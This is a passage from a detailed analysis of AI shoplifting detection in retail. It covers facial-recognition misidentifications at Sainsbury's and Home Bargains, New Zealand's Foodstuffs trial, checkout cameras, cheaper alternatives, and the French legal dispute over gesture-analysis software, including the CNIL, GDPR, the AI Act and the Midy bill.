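Sainsbury's also cites an accuracy rate of 99.98% for Facewatch, but does not say what the other 0.02% is a percentage of. Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026) reports that Facewatch has sent more than 50,000 alerts. If 0.02% of alerts are wrong, about 10 of those were mistakes, but if 0.02% of visits lead to a wrong match, a store with 20,000 weekly visits would flag four innocent people a week. SmarterArticles points out that the figure is not an independently audited error rate and does not measure whether people on Facewatch's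 watchlist did what staff accuse them of.

Byron Long was on the list by mistake. In April 2025, staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told him he had stolen £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. He had bought a £7 packet of cat treats on that visit, and the shop's footage confirmed that he had paid. Facewatch called the mistake human error. Even software that recognises faces perfectly can lead staff to confront an innocent person if that person was added to the list by mistake.

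Staff can also confront the wrong person after a correct match. On 6 August 2026, managers at a Sainsbury's in East Dulwich, south London, told Matt Arnold to leave while he was waiting to pay for shopping he had already scanned. Facewatch told Asian Trader that its alert was correct and that the store had mishandled it (*Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*). Sainsbury's also blamed human error and apologised. It suspended the system in that store but continued the wider expansion (Neerman, 2026, *Sainsbury’s sticks with facial recognition despite “false shoplifter” controversy*).

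Gondola's *Vals alarm bij Sainsbury's*, from a Belgian trade magazine, places what appears to be the same incident in Manchester and attributes it to the software mistaking the customer for a suspect. The location is probably wrong, because the known Manchester cases involved another chain, Home Bargains. In one, reported in May 2024, staff searched a 19-year-old woman's bag and ejected her after the system flagged her. In another, staff escorted Danielle Horan out of two branches after she was falsely accused of stealing toilet roll. Big Brother Watch's *Woman falsely accused of theft in a Home Bargains store* (2025) says she was one of more than 35 people who had contacted the campaign group about wrongful alerts by June 2025. This number can't be used to calculate an error rate, because people who complain to a campaign group are not a random sample.

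Some retailers use facial recognition more narrowly. Tesco announced a trial in 40 stores in which trained staff review footage of thefts and serious incidents and can then apply facial recognition to still images, according to Biometric Update's *Sainsbury’s rolls out Facewatch LFR, Tesco gets retrospective with Auror*. This spares most customers a face scan at the door but gives staff no live warning.

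### A larger trial in New Zealand

The strongest evidence on facial recognition in supermarkets comes from New Zealand. Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket co-operative, used it in 25 stores from February to September 2024, while the country's Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2025) ran an inquiry. The co-operative's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* cites an independent evaluation by the consultancy Scarlatti, which concluded that the system had prevented more than 100 serious incidents.

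The 16% reduction is about a third of the one Sainsbury's reported, but it is more credible because it comes from more stores and an outside evaluator. It measures a fall in harm, including assaults, so it does not show how much the stores' theft losses fell.

Foodstuffs' facial recognition system scanned almost 226 million faces and produced 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches, according to 1News' *Foodstuffs successfully trials facial recognition* (2025). It averaged about 42,000 scans per store per day, so it must have counted many visitors repeatedly. Each store received about ten alerts a month, compared with roughly 50 per shop in Veesion's 2022 figures. Facial recognition may therefore lead staff to approach fewer people than gesture analysis does, even though it takes a biometric measurement of everyone.

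Almost a third of the alerts were not confirmed as matches. Two trained employees had to verify each alert, RNZ (2025) reported, and this seems to have stopped most errors from reaching customers. Staff still approached the wrong person nine times and asked two of them to leave, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial*, a summary by the law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts, reports that Foodstuffs raised the similarity needed for a match from 90% to 92.5% after false matches harmed two people. A small shop with one person at the till could not copy the two-person check.

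The commissioner, Michael Webster, found the system highly intrusive because it collected every visitor's face, but he accepted that its safeguards made the trial lawful. He also warned that nobody had tested the software on New Zealand's population, so it might work less well for Māori and Pacific people. According to B2B News (2025), the inquiry set out to evaluate whether facial recognition reduces serious crime more than less intrusive alternatives. The 16% figure isn't enough to tell, because it doesn't show what the same stores would have achieved with more guards.

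Regulators elsewhere have reached different conclusions. According to Biometric Update, Québec's regulator barred the grocer Metro from running a facial recognition pilot in February 2025. Britain's regulator found in 2022 that Facewatch had broken data protection law in eight respects, but later took no enforcement action. It said this decision did not "give a green light to the blanket use of this technology", according to Big Brother Watch.

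### Checkout cameras at Intermarché

Checkout cameras cover a much smaller part of the shop. Since March 2024, an Intermarché supermarket in La Farlède, in southern France, has used a system from the checkout manufacturer Diebold Nixdorf at its self-service tills. It detects unscanned products, stacked products, and customers who leave without paying. The customer sees a message on the screen, and an attendant receives an alert on a mobile device.

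The on-screen message helps shoppers who have made an honest mistake. They can scan the forgotten yoghurt themselves, and nobody has to decide whether they meant to steal it. The software also has firmer evidence than systems that look for gestures in the aisles, such as a hand going into a coat, because it can compare what the camera shows with what the till has recorded.

Les Mousquetaires, the group that owns the Intermarché brand, is preparing to install an AI system meant to reduce stock losses in more of its stores. ESM's *France’s Groupement Les Mousquetaires To Roll Out AI-Powered Shrink Reduction Solution*, an article written in partnership with Diebold Nixdorf, reports that with the system, erroneous transactions fell from 3% to less than 1% and cashier interventions fell by nearly 15%.

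The supplier and the retailer both have an interest in a good result, and the figure comes from a single store. The figure also combines theft with mistakes. A customer who forgets to scan a bag of onions and one who deliberately doesn't scan a steak each count as one erroneous transaction, although the steak costs the shop far more. The shop would save about €20 per 1,000 transactions if most of the 20 errors involved €1 products, and about €200 if they involved €10 products. The article gives neither the value of the errors nor the shop's method for counting them before it had the cameras.

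These systems can still annoy innocent customers. Sainsbury's has similar cameras that replay the customer's packing on the screen, and Particle News reports complaints that light items set them off by mistake. The systems also miss anyone who hides a product in the aisles and pays for the rest of their shopping normally. The customer in Bordeaux, for example, could have scanned a loaf of bread with the cheese still in her coat. They are also no use in shops without self-checkouts.

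A shop can also reduce theft at self-checkouts by having fewer of them. Prakash (2023) reported that self-checkouts are hard to oversee and make theft easier, a problem Marks & Spencer had seen in its stores. A cashier who scans the products prevents most scanning errors without new surveillance, but the shop has to pay the cashier.

### Guards, tags, cabinets and layout

Unlike cameras, guards can respond to a theft as well as notice it. But they are expensive. If a security company charged €25 an hour, the €2,400 Gharbi spends on software each year would buy 96 hours, less than two hours a week. Guards can also be more intrusive than cameras, for example when one follows a teenager from aisle to aisle because of his clothes.

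Security tags need no information about customers, since the gate at the door reacts only to the tagged product. At an assumed cost of 10 cents each, including labour, €2,400 would pay for 24,000 tags. They make sense for spirits and razor blades but not for a €1 chocolate bar. A tag works wherever the thief hides the product, unless he removes or shields the tag. But if a cashier forgets to deactivate one, the alarm sounds in front of other customers, which may embarrass an innocent person more than a video clip sent silently to a manager's phone.

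Locked cabinets make theft much harder, but honest customers have to find an employee with the key, and some will give up. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 bottles of a spirit a year at a profit of €2 each and loses 20 bottles that cost it €15 each. A cabinet that stops all the thefts saves €300, before counting the price of the cabinet. If 10% of buyers give up, the shop loses €200 in profit and is €100 better off. If 20% give up, it is €100 worse off.

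Shops can change their layout by moving expensive products closer to the till and lowering shelves that block the staff's view. Fitzgerald writes that the Loss Prevention Research Council, an American industry laboratory, promotes ceiling screens that show customers their own image as they walk in. The screens remind customers that a camera is filming them but do not analyse what they do. Some British retailers have tried attentive service, on the theory that a thief is less likely to steal after an employee has offered to help.

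Sainsbury's already had exit barriers, store detectives, staff-worn cameras and product security when it announced its trial of Facewatch facial recognition. *Everyone deserves to feel safe* (Sainsbury's, 2025) said incidents were rising despite these measures. But Sainsbury's gave no separate result for any of them, so it's unclear from this case whether more tags or detectives would have worked as well as Facewatch.

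### What can be compared?

The evidence supports a rough order of intrusiveness. Tags, cabinets and layout are the least intrusive because they collect no data about customers. Checkout cameras come next, since they analyse only one stage of the visit, followed by gesture-analysis software, which covers the whole shop. Facial recognition with a shared watchlist is the most intrusive because it identifies people and passes accusations between shops. Guards have no fixed place in this order because their intrusiveness depends so much on whom they watch and how they behave.

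The three technologies can't be ranked by effectiveness, because the available figures measure different things. Foodstuffs reported a reduction in harm, Intermarché reported a reduction in checkout errors, and Midy gave a range for theft with no published method. Facial recognition has the best evidence of the three, but that evidence mainly concerns violence and repeat offenders. It is a poor basis for choosing a system to prevent food theft by customers who haven't been caught before.

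The measures also deal with different kinds of theft, so the best choice depends on what a shop is losing. If most of the lost value is in a few expensive products, tags are the obvious first choice. If the losses come from unscanned goods, checkout cameras or more cashiers address the cause directly. The case for gesture-analysis software is strongest where customers hide many kinds of cheap products that aren't worth tagging and the shop can't afford a guard.

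Researchers could test that case by adding another group of shops to the randomised trial of gesture analysis. Each shop in this group would spend the price of a software subscription on tags, better sightlines or extra staff hours, depending on which goods were missing from its inventory. If losses fell as much in these shops as in those with the software, the argument that small shops need to analyse their customers' movements would be much weaker.

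## Is it legal in France today?

The CNIL considers gesture-analysis software in shops illegal because no law specifically allows it. No court appears to have ruled on its use in a shop, so this is a regulator's reading of the law, not a final judgment. That reading became harder to challenge in January 2026, when the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, sided with the CNIL in a similar dispute about street cameras. Some supporters of the Midy bill also accept it. According to Midy's record of the committee debate, Brigitte Liso told her colleagues that the technology is currently possible only where a law provides for it.

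### The CNIL's argument

The CNIL set out its position on "augmented" cameras in public spaces in July 2022. It reasoned that an ordinary camera only records customers, while the software also extracts information about each of them. It concluded that adding the software is more than a technical improvement and changes the cameras' nature ("une modification de leur nature").

This first step matters because the 1995 rules on shop cameras, now in article L. 251-2 of the internal security code, don't mention automatic analysis. If software changes what a camera is, a permit for the camera does not cover the software. The lawyers Conerardy and Estanol (2024) point out in *Intelligence artificielle et videosurveillance entre controverses et defis juridiques* that the CNIL doesn't treat this omission as a general ban on augmented cameras. But the CNIL holds that cameras installed under the code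 need a specific legal text before anyone adds analysis software.

The GDPR protects any information about an identified or identifiable person, including a recognisable image of someone whose name nobody knows. Analysing an image counts as processing even if the software deletes it a second later. The GDPR therefore protects every shopper in view, including those who never trigger an alert.

Article 6 of the GDPR requires a legal basis for all this processing and lists six. A shop can't rely on consent, because consent requires a free and clear choice. Nacera Bekhat of the CNIL said in Baqué's interview that walking through an aisle does not mean agreeing to data processing. Four other bases cover contracts, legal obligations, emergencies and public tasks. That leaves "legitimate interests", which a shop can use if it has a genuine interest, needs the processing to pursue it, and does not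 override the rights of the people concerned.

Preventing theft is a genuine interest, but the other two conditions are harder to meet. The *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables* (2024), a legal summary by the regulator CNIL that mainly concerns cameras on public roads, states that an operator must show in advance that its system is necessary and proportionate. The operator must consider how well the system works and whether less intrusive means exist. The poor evidence on false alarms and stock loss is therefore a legal problem for shops as well as a commercial one.

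### Why shoppers can't object

If an organisation relies on legitimate interests to process a person's data, that person can object under Article 21 "at any time", for reasons related to their own situation. The organisation must then stop processing the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim.

If a customer with a tremor objects to the manager that the software may misread her movements, the manager can ignore alerts about her, but the software will still analyse her whenever she walks past a camera. The software would have to recognise her to leave her out, and facial recognition would be more intrusive than the analysis she objected to. The shop could instead give her a badge that makes the software ignore its wearer, but thieves would ask for badges too.

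The CNIL says that most augmented cameras film people automatically and can't skip those who have objected, and that in other cases a right to object would defeat the purpose of the system. Its points concern augmented cameras in general, but Bekhat applied the second to shops. Midy also told the committee that a right to object would not be very practical.

Article 23 allows a country to restrict the right to object if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and serves one of several listed aims, which include preventing crime and protecting other people's rights. The country must do this through a legislative measure that sets out the purpose, limits and safeguards. Neither a shop nor its supplier can grant itself this exemption, so the CNIL wants a law, and Midy's bill was an attempt to provide one.

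In its summary, the CNIL accepts that a text that is "à minima réglementaire" (at least a regulation), such as a government decree, would be enough for Article 23. It asks for an act of Parliament on a separate ground, Article 34 of the French constitution, which reserves the basic guarantees of civil liberties for the legislature, but there it refers mainly to public authorities that use cameras to detect offences. Bekhat nevertheless called for a law for shops. A decree would be quicker, but it would be open to challenge from anyone who thinks that searching a whole shop for thieves is a matter for Parliament.

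Software that only produces statistics faces fewer restrictions. A shop could count the people in each aisle without offering them a right to object, provided the results were anonymous and nobody used them for an immediate decision. A shoplifting alert meets neither condition, because it shows a particular customer and prompts staff to act.

The argument about objections is weaker because Article 21 of the GDPR lets an organisation refuse some of them. A shop could argue that its interest in preventing theft is compelling, but it would have to weigh each customer's reasons and be able to stop analysing that customer if those reasons outweighed its own. A shop that can't exclude one person has to refuse every objection or switch the software off for everyone.

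Ordinary cameras can't avoid filming someone who objects either, but Parliament has regulated them in the internal security code. Much therefore depends on the CNIL's first step. If the software is only a better way of watching the screen, the existing rules might cover it, but they don't if it changes the nature of the camera.

### What the Conseil d'État has decided

The Conseil d'État ruled on that first step on 30 January 2026, in a case brought by the city of Nice. The city wanted software to monitor its street cameras for vehicles parked illegally outside schools during opening hours and to alert the municipal police. The CNIL had advised in May 2025 that existing law did not permit this, and Nice asked the court to annul the opinion.

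The Conseil d'État (2026) refused. It held that article L. 251-2 allows cameras but can't, without an express provision, be read as authorising "systematic and automated analysis" of their images, and that no other provision authorised the city's system. The decision came two days after the law committee approved the Midy bill.

The ruling weakens the legal position of shops, because their cameras depend on the same article. It concerned software that looks for badly parked cars outside a school, which reveals much less about people than software that examines how each customer handles goods. If the code's silence isn't enough to permit the parking software, it is hard to see how it could permit the shops' software.

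The ruling undermines the claim that a camera permit already covers the software, but it does not settle the matter for shops. Nice is a public authority and needs a legal power for what it does, while a private business is generally free to do what the law doesn't forbid. A shop could therefore argue that it needs only a legal basis under the GDPR. The court did not consider that argument, and it had no reason to rule on legitimate interests or the right to object.

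An earlier decision involved Veesion itself. According to La Quadrature du Net's July 2024 post on the company, the CNIL had found the software unlawful and wanted notices in shops to tell customers so. Veesion asked the Conseil d'État for an urgent order against this demand. In order no. 495153 of 21 June 2024, the judge sided with the company, finding that the CNIL had exceeded its powers by asking for the notices.

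Veesion won only a provisional order against the CNIL's demand for notices. A French judge who hears urgent applications does not decide the main dispute, but typically considers whether the matter is urgent and whether there is serious doubt about the contested decision. Other judges may reach the opposite conclusion after a full hearing. The order does not make the software lawful or prevent the CNIL from opening sanction proceedings on other grounds.

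The order does have a practical effect, because without it thousands of shoppers would have learned from notices at the door that the regulator, the CNIL, considered the cameras illegal. Shopkeepers would have had to explain why they were still using them. Customers now have to read the news to find out the CNIL's view.

### Veesion's defence

Veesion argues that its product is legal because it identifies nobody, collects no biometric data, and only helps people make decisions with cameras that are already lawful. Each of these claims is at least partly right.

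Veesion stresses that its software can't follow a particular customer, even one who has stolen something, which reduces the risk to shoppers considerably. But the GDPR covers people who can be identified as well as those who already have been, and staff who receive a clip can recognise a regular customer or walk over to her. The GDPR therefore still applies to the footage, although Veesion's claim helps to show that the software is proportionate.

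The claim about biometric data is stronger. Article 4 of the GDPR defines biometric data as data that come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Gesture analysis meets the first condition, since the software processes behaviour such as a hand going into a coat. It probably doesn't meet the second, because thousands of customers make that gesture in much the same way.

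The legal position is less clear for longer sequences of movement. Researchers can recognise people by their gait, so a system that recorded a customer's joint positions as she crossed the shop might hold data that could identify her. Even then, Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. Veesion says it has no such aim. According to Conerardy and Estanol, the CNIL also uses that aim to distinguish biometric cameras from augmented ones.

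La Quadrature du Net (2024) prepared a complaint about cameras in railway stations. The railway company SNCF was testing software on 100 cameras at the Gare du Nord in Paris that would quickly link an abandoned bag to its owner. SNCF stated that it would process no biometric data, but finding the owner means picking out the same person in different images, which is much closer to recognising someone than detecting a gesture is. A shop system would also come closer to recognising people if it followed a customer from the dairy aisle to the till to check whether she had paid for the cheese. That feature would prevent some false accusations, but it would weaken Veesion's legal position.

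Veesion is probably right on the biometric question under the GDPR. This doesn't defeat the CNIL's argument, which concerns ordinary personal data and doesn't depend on biometrics.

Veesion's description of its product as a decision aid is relevant to a different rule, Article 22 of the GDPR. This gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The article usually won't apply if a shopkeeper watches the clip and decides what to do, but it could if staff confronted everyone the software flagged. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it, and a customer could make the same argument against a shop that treats each alert as proof. Even when a person makes the final decision, the software has already analysed everyone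 in view.

The software has the same purpose as the cameras, which makes the processing easier to justify, but the GDPR regulates the means as well as the purpose. A permit for the cameras therefore doesn't automatically cover the software, just as a permit for guards to watch the screens wouldn't allow them to search every bag.

The stored alerts raise a less-discussed problem under Article 10 of the GDPR, which allows data about criminal offences to be processed only under the control of an official authority or when the law authorises it. A clip labelled as a suspicious gesture may not count as offence data, because it doesn't record a theft. An entry that lists the type and value of the stolen goods and links to footage of the suspect comes much closer. French data protection law allows victims to process such data for a limited time to prepare legal action. That exception would cover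 a file for the police better than clips a manager keeps to recognise people.

The company's best argument is probably the one it made to the European Data Protection Board. The GDPR largely replaced prior authorisation with a duty on each organisation to assess and justify its own processing. It also applies throughout the EU, so if Article 21 required a special law for this software in France, the same reasoning would apply in every other member state. Retailers also have doubts about the need for a law. The trade body Perifem agreed with the CNIL in its *Réponse à consultation* (2022) that specific rules would increase legal certainty, but it argued from existing law. A French court that shared these doubts could ask the Court of Justice what an effective right to object requires, and the answer would bind regulators across the EU.

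### Do shops have to tell customers?

The GDPR requires French shops to inform customers when they use behavioural AI surveillance, although France has no separate law on notices for this software. Euronews (2026) was misleading when it reported that France has no such requirement.

Under Article 13, an organisation that collects personal data directly from someone must tell them at the time, among other things, who is responsible, the purpose and legal basis, who receives the data, how long the organisation keeps them, and what rights the person has. A shop that relies on legitimate interests must also state those interests, and Article 21 requires it to draw attention to the right to object. According to the CNIL's 2024 summary, the duty to inform means that operators of augmented cameras must tell people that the cameras are "augmented" and what the system does, partly because people would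 otherwise have no contact with it or reason to notice it.

A sign with a picture of a camera and the words "video surveillance" is therefore not enough. Customers would reasonably assume that a person might watch the footage, not that software was examining how they handled goods. A short sign at the entrance could give the main facts and direct people to a full notice at the till or online.

The law committee approved an amendment that may have added to the confusion. *Amendement N° CL25* (Midy, 2026) proposed that shops inform the public in advance, by any appropriate means, that they use algorithmic processing. This would have made an existing duty more explicit for this software, but a reader could easily think the duty was new.

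Writing an honest notice is difficult for a shop that uses the software today. The notice would have to tell customers that they can object and explain how, but the system can't exclude those who do. Telling customers to shop elsewhere doesn't solve this, because Article 21 gives them a right to stop the processing, not just to avoid the shop. A good notice doesn't make unlawful processing lawful, but it lets customers decide whether to enter and gives them the information they need to complain.

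### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, bans a few uses of AI and sets conditions for others classed as high-risk. It applies alongside the GDPR. Nice argued that its parking software was not high-risk under the act, and the Conseil d'État replied that even if this were so, national law did not permit the software. A shop that complied with the AI Act could therefore still break data protection law.

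| Rule | When it applies | Gesture-analysis software |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Since 2 February 2025 | Probably outside the ban if it reacts to observed gestures |
| Ban on live remote biometric identification for law enforcement, with exceptions | Since 2 February 2025 | Outside the ban, since it identifies nobody |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | Since 2 February 2025 | A risk if the software interprets employees' behaviour |
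| Duty to inform people about emotion recognition | Since 2 August 2026 | Depends on whether it infers intentions |
| Obligations for high-risk systems | Due on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses | Possible if it infers intentions or monitors employees |

The AI Act's ban on crime prediction probably does not cover software that responds only to observed gestures, even if headlines say it catches thieves "before they even steal". The ban covers systems that assess a person's risk of committing an offence solely from a profile or personality traits. It would apply to software that flagged a customer because of his age, his neighbourhood and how often he visited, but an alert that a customer has put a cheese in his coat is based on something he has just done. The act also exempts systems that support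 a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. That exemption may not fit perfectly, because concealing an item before the till is not yet theft.

The AI Act's rules on biometric systems are more of a problem for Veesion, because the Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR and does not require the data to allow unique identification. Data from the technical processing of someone's behaviour can be enough, and gesture analysis seems to produce such data. The claim that the software uses no biometric data may therefore be right under the GDPR but wrong under the AI Act.

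The difference matters because the act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Inferring that a customer plans to steal means inferring an intention. Veesion could answer that its software only recognises gestures and that the shopkeeper decides what they mean. The act's introductory text supports this argument, since it excludes the mere detection of visible gestures, such as hand movements, unless the system uses them to infer emotions. A caption reading "product placed in bag" would fit that exclusion better than one reading "suspicious gesture".

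The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on banned AI practices discuss a very similar case, a supermarket that uses cameras to detect suspicious customers. The Commission says the ban on inferring emotions at work doesn't cover this use, provided that the system doesn't track employees and has sufficient safeguards. The first condition is hard to meet because staff spend all day in front of the same cameras. A system offered for detecting employee theft may also fall into a second high-risk category, which covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour.

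If a regulator classified the software as emotion recognition, shops would have to tell customers that it was operating. The act makes an exception for systems that the law permits for detecting crime, but a French shop could hardly rely on that while the CNIL says that no law permits the software.

### Has the CNIL punished anyone?

The CNIL has not publicly sanctioned any shop or supplier for using gesture-analysis software, or ordered shops to switch it off. It has investigated Veesion and repeatedly stated its view of the software. It also answered written questions from Midy, who said he had followed all its recommendations when he rewrote his bill.

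Nobody outside the CNIL can rule out an unpublished measure. The regulator uses a simplified procedure for cases without particular legal difficulty, and it can't name the organisations it punishes this way. In November 2026 the CNIL announced that it had imposed 38 such sanctions since June, for breaches including the misuse of cookies and poor data security. The CNIL's *Tables Informatique & Libertés* (2025), a digest of its decisions, explains that many decisions remain unpublished and that it conceals the names of the companies involved. These unpublished decisions could include a formal notice to a shop. However, the simplified procedure would be an odd choice for a dispute that depends on an unsettled reading of Article 21.

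The CNIL has also acted over cameras in other settings. It issued formal notices to six municipalities after checks on video-analysis software such as BriefCam (CNIL, 2024). It also applies its rules to small private businesses, as shown by its position on tobacconists' age-estimation cameras (National Committee Against Smoking, *"Augmented" cameras in tobacco shops*, 2025). In September 2025 it fined the Paris department store La Samaritaine €100,000 for hiding cameras in its stockrooms after a rise in thefts (EDPB, *Hidden cameras*). That case shows that a real theft problem does not excuse unlawful surveillance, although it did not involve gesture analysis.

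### Why shops keep using it

The CNIL cannot force a particular shop to stop just by stating a position. It has to open a case, establish the facts and issue a decision that the shop can challenge in court. In the Nice case, the process took almost three years. The CNIL inspected the city in April 2023, demanded an impact assessment in November 2024 and gave its opinion in May 2025, and the court ruled in January 2026.

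The CNIL can't repeat this for each of the 2,000 to 3,000 shops. Under the GDPR, the shop is normally the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, so it carries the main legal responsibility even though it knows far less about the software than Veesion does. Acting against Veesion, the supplier, would be more efficient, but Veesion would certainly contest it, and the CNIL would risk losing a case on which its whole position depends.

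Complaints would help the CNIL choose its targets, and 23 of its 38 recent simplified sanctions began with a complaint. According to Bekhat's interview, retail accounted for 19% of all complaints to the CNIL in 2024. But people are less likely to report the software if a shop breaks its duty to inform customers.

The financial risk looks small to a shopkeeper. Gharbi's pharmacy gains perhaps €1,600 a year from the software after paying for it. The maximum fine under the simplified procedure is €20,000, so she would lose money on average only if her chance of receiving that fine exceeded 8% a year. The 38 sanctions in five months correspond to about 90 a year. Even if all of them had gone to shops with gesture-analysis software, the risk for each shop would be only 3% to 5% a year, and most or all of the sanctions concerned something else.

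This calculation leaves out the ordinary procedure, under which the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A fine near that limit is implausible for a pharmacy, but a large chain risks a much larger fine than a pharmacy does. That may be one reason the users who speak publicly are mostly independent shops and franchises.

The National Assembly's vote also gives shopkeepers some reason to expect that AI shoplifting detection will become legal before the CNIL inspects them. If the CNIL punished shops before then, it would be punishing them for something that a majority of voting deputies wanted to permit.

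## What would the proposed law allow, and why has it not passed?

The Midy bill would let shops use gesture-analysis software until 31 December 2027 if an official body had certified the software and the prefect had approved its use in the shop. It has not become law because the Senate has not adopted it. A second attempt failed in July 2026, when a joint committee of both houses removed the same provision from the RIPOST law. If Parliament passed the bill, opponents would probably challenge it before the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution. In 2023 the Council upheld a similar experiment for the Olympic Games partly because it excluded risks to property, and protecting property is the whole purpose of the Midy bill.

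### From a permanent right to a short trial

The bill that Midy and his colleagues filed in March 2025 was much looser than the one the Assembly adopted. Midy (2026) explains in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi visant à améliorer la protection* that the original bill would have added a permanent article to the internal security code, allowing shops at particular risk of assault or theft to analyse their footage to protect people and property. The bill didn't specify live footage, so shops could also have searched their recordings. The analysis had to be legitimate and proportionate, but it didn't need a prefect's approval.

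On 28 January 2026 the law committee adopted seven amendments to Midy's bill, proposed by Midy himself and Élisabeth de Maistre. The amendments turned the permanent right into an experiment, with most safeguards taken from the Olympic law. In the version that Midy and colleagues sent to the full Assembly, the experiment would have run for almost six years. On 2 February the Assembly accepted an earlier end date proposed by Florent Boudié, the committee's chair, who argued that an experiment should be short.

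| | Original bill | Committee version | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Permanent | To 31 December 2031 | To 31 December 2027 |
| Purpose | Safety of people and property | Preventing theft | Preventing theft |
| Places | Shops and shopping centres | Any place open to the public at particular risk of assault or theft | Retail shops, large stores and shopping centres at particular risk of theft |
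| Footage | Live or recorded | Live | Live |
| Longest authorisation | None needed | Five years | Until the experiment ends |
| Evaluation report | None | By 31 December 2029 | By 30 September 2027 |

The committee made the bill stricter in most respects but widened the list of places it covered, and the Assembly narrowed that list again. Cyrielle Chatelain argued against the bill using the example of a visit to the hairdresser, which applied to the committee's version but not the adopted one.

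### The vote and the debate

Few deputies took part. The Assemblée nationale's record of 2 February shows no more than 114 of the 577 deputies in any vote.

| Proposal on 2 February | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the bill before debating it | 24 | 62 |
| Delete its only article | 30 | 83 |
| End the experiment in 2027 instead of 2031 | 65 | 17 |
| Limit it to shops and shopping centres | 51 | 35 |
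| Drop the reference to assault | 48 | 35 |
| Bring the text into line with the 2023 constitutional ruling | 15 | 66 |
| Guarantee customers a right to object | 18 | 73 |

The debate resumed two weeks later with even fewer deputies. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du lundi 16 février 2026* (2026), between 50 and 54 took part in the recorded votes on Midy's drafting changes. The Assembly adopted the bill the same day. The vote of 83 to 30 against deleting the article reflects the balance of opinion better than those technical votes.

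Midy's group, its ally Horizons and the National Rally supported the bill. De Maistre's conservatives wanted tighter conditions first. Olivier Fayssat, of the right-wing UDR group, complained that the bill was one more temporary trial and would probably do neither good nor harm, but said his group would probably vote for it. La France insoumise, the Socialists, the Ecologists and the Communists opposed it. The centrist Éric Martineau, whose group often votes with Midy's, said his group could neither support nor oppose the bill. He accepted such software at large events with a terrorist risk, but not as a lasting way to protect private commercial interests.

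De Maistre argued that the existing response to theft had failed because only 10% of complaints about shoplifting end in a conviction, so shopkeepers stop filing them. She added that shops pass the cost of theft on to honest customers. These are reasons to act against theft, but they don't show that software is the right measure. As evidence for the software, Midy cited two organic shops as well as his general estimate. One in Quiberon, in Brittany, had reportedly cut thefts by 90% in a few weeks, and another in Mirepoix, in the south-west, by two-thirds. He had found both examples on a news site for the organic trade. Midy also said that the experiment would document the software's effectiveness. Hadrien Clouet, of La France insoumise, replied that its effectiveness could not be very clear if it still needed documenting.

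Élisa Martin answered that simpler measures had also reduced theft. She told the Assembly that removing blind spots had reduced it by 22% in three months in Toulouse, and that curved mirrors had reduced it by 38% in Lyon. She named no study for either figure, so her numbers are no stronger than Midy's. But if a mirror can achieve a reduction in the middle of his range of 20% to 50%, it is hard to argue legally that a shop needs to analyse its customers' movements.

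Hervé Saulignac and Jean-François Coulomme said that some people steal because they cannot afford food, a problem software does not solve. Several opponents also expected large chains to benefit more than small shops. The software's current price doesn't support that prediction, but the bill's conditions might, because each shop would have to prepare an application, train staff and keep records. A chain can spread that work across hundreds of shops, while a pharmacist would have to do it alone or pay the supplier to help.

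Stéphane Lenormand, from the small LIOT group, objected that deputies had neither an impact study nor an opinion from the Conseil d'État. Boudié replied that this was true of every bill proposed by members of parliament. His point is fair for impact studies, but the Assembly's president can ask the Conseil d'État for an opinion on a member's bill. An opinion would have been useful here because so much of the debate concerned the constitution.

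### What a shop would have to do

A shop can currently subscribe and start receiving alerts. Under the text the Assemblée nationale sent to the Senate, a pharmacy like Latifa Gharbi's would first have to wait for three decisions.

The government would first issue a decree, after consulting the CNIL. The decree would list the events the software may report, the types of shop that may use it, and the training staff need before they can see alerts. This training would have to cover civil liberties and ethics.

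An official body would then have to certify the supplier's software and publish the certificate. Midy told the law committee that the body would be ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, but the text leaves the choice to the decree. The software would have to be tested in conditions similar to real use, with a validation report. The supplier would have to provide full technical documentation and show how it prevents and corrects errors and bias.

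Finally, the pharmacy would apply to the prefect with an impact assessment setting out the expected benefit and the risks to customers. The prefect could approve the application only if the use was proportionate, and would have to publish a decision with reasons. The pharmacy would have to tell customers about the software beforehand and, once it was running, keep a register of who had access to alerts and what staff did about each one.

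This need for prior approval would change current practice more than any other condition. The proposed law has no grace period for the 2,000 to 3,000 shops that already use the software, so they would have to switch it off until they had permission or go on using it unlawfully. If they all applied, the prefect of each of France's roughly 100 *départements* would have to decide 20 to 30 applications on average. If a tenth of the country's 300,000 shops applied, the average would rise to about 300. Prefects might then approve standard applications written by suppliers without looking closely at each shop.

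Publication would also provide the first reliable count of French shops that use the software, and customers could find out which ones they are.

Certification would be almost as large a change, since no independent body currently tests these products for French shops. But the proposed law sets no maximum number of false alarms and no minimum share of thefts that the software must detect, so a product could be certified and still perform badly unless the certifying body set its own limits.

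Another rule could force suppliers to change their products. The software would be allowed to report only "predetermined events", which suits a model that recognises someone putting a product into a coat. The rule would be hard to reconcile with a model that flags any unusual movement, or with Veesion's category for ambiguous gestures.

Suppliers also could not train their models on footage from shop cameras, so Veesion would have to stop any training on clips from its French customers. This would protect shoppers but might make the software less accurate. The text also requires training data to be representative, and staged thefts may not meet that standard. Suppliers could still use footage from abroad. The text doesn't mention models already trained on footage from French shops.

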